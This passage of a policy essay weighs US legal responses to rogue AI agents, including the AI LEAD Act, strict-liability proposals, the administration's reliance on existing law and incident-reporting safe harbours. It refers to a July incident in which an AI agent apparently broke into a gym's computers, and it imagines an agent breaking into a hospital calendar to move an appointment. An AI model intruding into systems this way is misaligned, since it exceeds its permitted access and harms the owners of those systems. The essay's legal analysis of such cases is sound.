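The AI LEAD Act has an advantage over ordinary product law because it could apply to agents that nobody had sold. Its definition of a developer includes someone who makes a system for their own use. But the Senate Judiciary Committee lists only individuals, groups of individuals and attorneys general as able to sue, even though the Act's liability sections refer to harm to businesses. Hugging Face might therefore have to persuade an attorney general to bring the case.

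The AI LEAD Act would also apply to lawsuits filed after its enactment over earlier harm. Claimants would have four years from when they discovered, or should have discovered, the harm and its cause, so if Congress passed the Act soon, someone could sue under it over the July intrusion until about July 2030. Liability for past conduct can compensate victims, but it comes too late to make anyone more careful. The US Constitution forbids punishing people under a criminal law passed after the event, so the AI Agent Accountability Act could lead to prosecutions only for break-ins that happen after it becomes law.

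Paul Ohm's suggestions would also leave a gap. LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, reports that Ohm proposed strict liability for developers and operators when a cyber incident causes serious physical injury or death. That rule would not have applied in July, because nobody was hurt. For other losses, Ohm suggested letting people sue under the hacking statute if an agent commits a cyberattack.

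### The administration's case for existing law

The Trump administration would rather rely on lawsuits under current law. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) names Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead AI adviser, as supporters. Trump has also said that the Justice Department should intervene if models get out of hand. In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, Sacks said the current fear of AI is "becoming a panic".

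A reasonable argument for waiting is that courts have adapted the law of negligence to railways, cars and medicines, while a statute written in the months after one alarming incident may fit the next one badly. Ohm told the Senate that the flexibility of the common law is its "genius", and thought that state tort law and the Federal Trade Commission could both hold AI companies to account, but also urged Congress to adopt strict liability.

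The doubts arise partly because the courts have decided so little. Eastland reports that few precedents establish who is liable for a rogue agent or how careful a developer must be. Ben Hayum, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, said it is unsettled whether users share responsibility for what they tell a model to do. Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, supports using liability to control agents but proposes three changes to make it work.

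Existing law seems most adequate when a commercial agent injures somebody, because the victim can sue for negligence or a defective product. It is least adequate for the cases that prompted the debate, intrusions like the one in July, because the criminal statute requires intent and much of the victim's loss may not count.

The administration has also asked companies for things that current law may not require. On 9 October its AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, declared that companies must "immediately disclose incidents involving their models" or face unspecified consequences. Senator Ruben Gallego had raised the lack of any requirement to report rogue models at Hawley's hearing on 30 September. The executives who met Trump on 29 September signed a commitment to controls and audits. It isn't legally binding, though Trump called it "morally binding", Roll Call reports.

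In November the task force changed its approach and, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, urged agencies to limit the regulatory liability of companies that report critical incidents. This is a more sensible safe harbour than the one in Illinois, because it rewards a company for revealing a break-in that might otherwise stay hidden. It should not reduce what the company owes its victims, though, and it needs an exception for companies that repeatedly report the same failure. It also means that an administration that relies on existing liability is asking its agencies to enforce some of it less.

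Hawley has little support for new liability among other Republicans on the subcommittee. Most of them stressed competition with China, and Senator Joni Ernst said the country must continue to innovate. Democrats at the hearing were more interested in mandatory safety standards and reviews.

### One standard or several

All these proposals assume that someone can sensibly define what a rule covers. Abraham and Sharkey consider this the central problem of AI liability, more important than the difficulty of seeing inside a model. They argue that tort law has moved over the centuries from many special rules towards a nearly uniform standard of care, and that AI requires a move back towards special rules. Depending on the use and the type of harm, they would apply negligence, product liability, strict liability or a statutory scheme.

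They reject three simpler answers as usually unworkable: treating all AI as a product, treating it all as a service subject to negligence, and protecting all AI companies the way Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects websites from liability for what their users post. Examples from earlier in the debate support this view. Product law is hard to apply to agents that nobody has sold, negligence law often doesn't cover purely financial loss, and immunity would leave the gym to repair its own computers.

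The case for one rule is strongest for general-purpose agents. The same agent may read a medical scan and book a gym class, and its developer has to decide how to test it before knowing which tasks it will be given. If an agent breaks into a hospital's calendar to move its user's appointment, lawyers will disagree about whether the case is medical or clerical, and the victim will have to pay to litigate the question. Insurers would also find it easier to collect useful data under one rule than under a dozen. A single negligence rule can still fit different uses, because the care it requires rises with the danger.

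Courts already apply different rules to the same person. A surgeon is held to a driver's standard on the road and a doctor's standard in the operating theatre. This works because driving and surgery are easy to tell apart. For autonomous agents, the kind of violation may be easier to identify than the field in which the agent was working. A judge can usually tell whether an agent broke into a computer without deciding whether it was acting as a medical agent at the time.
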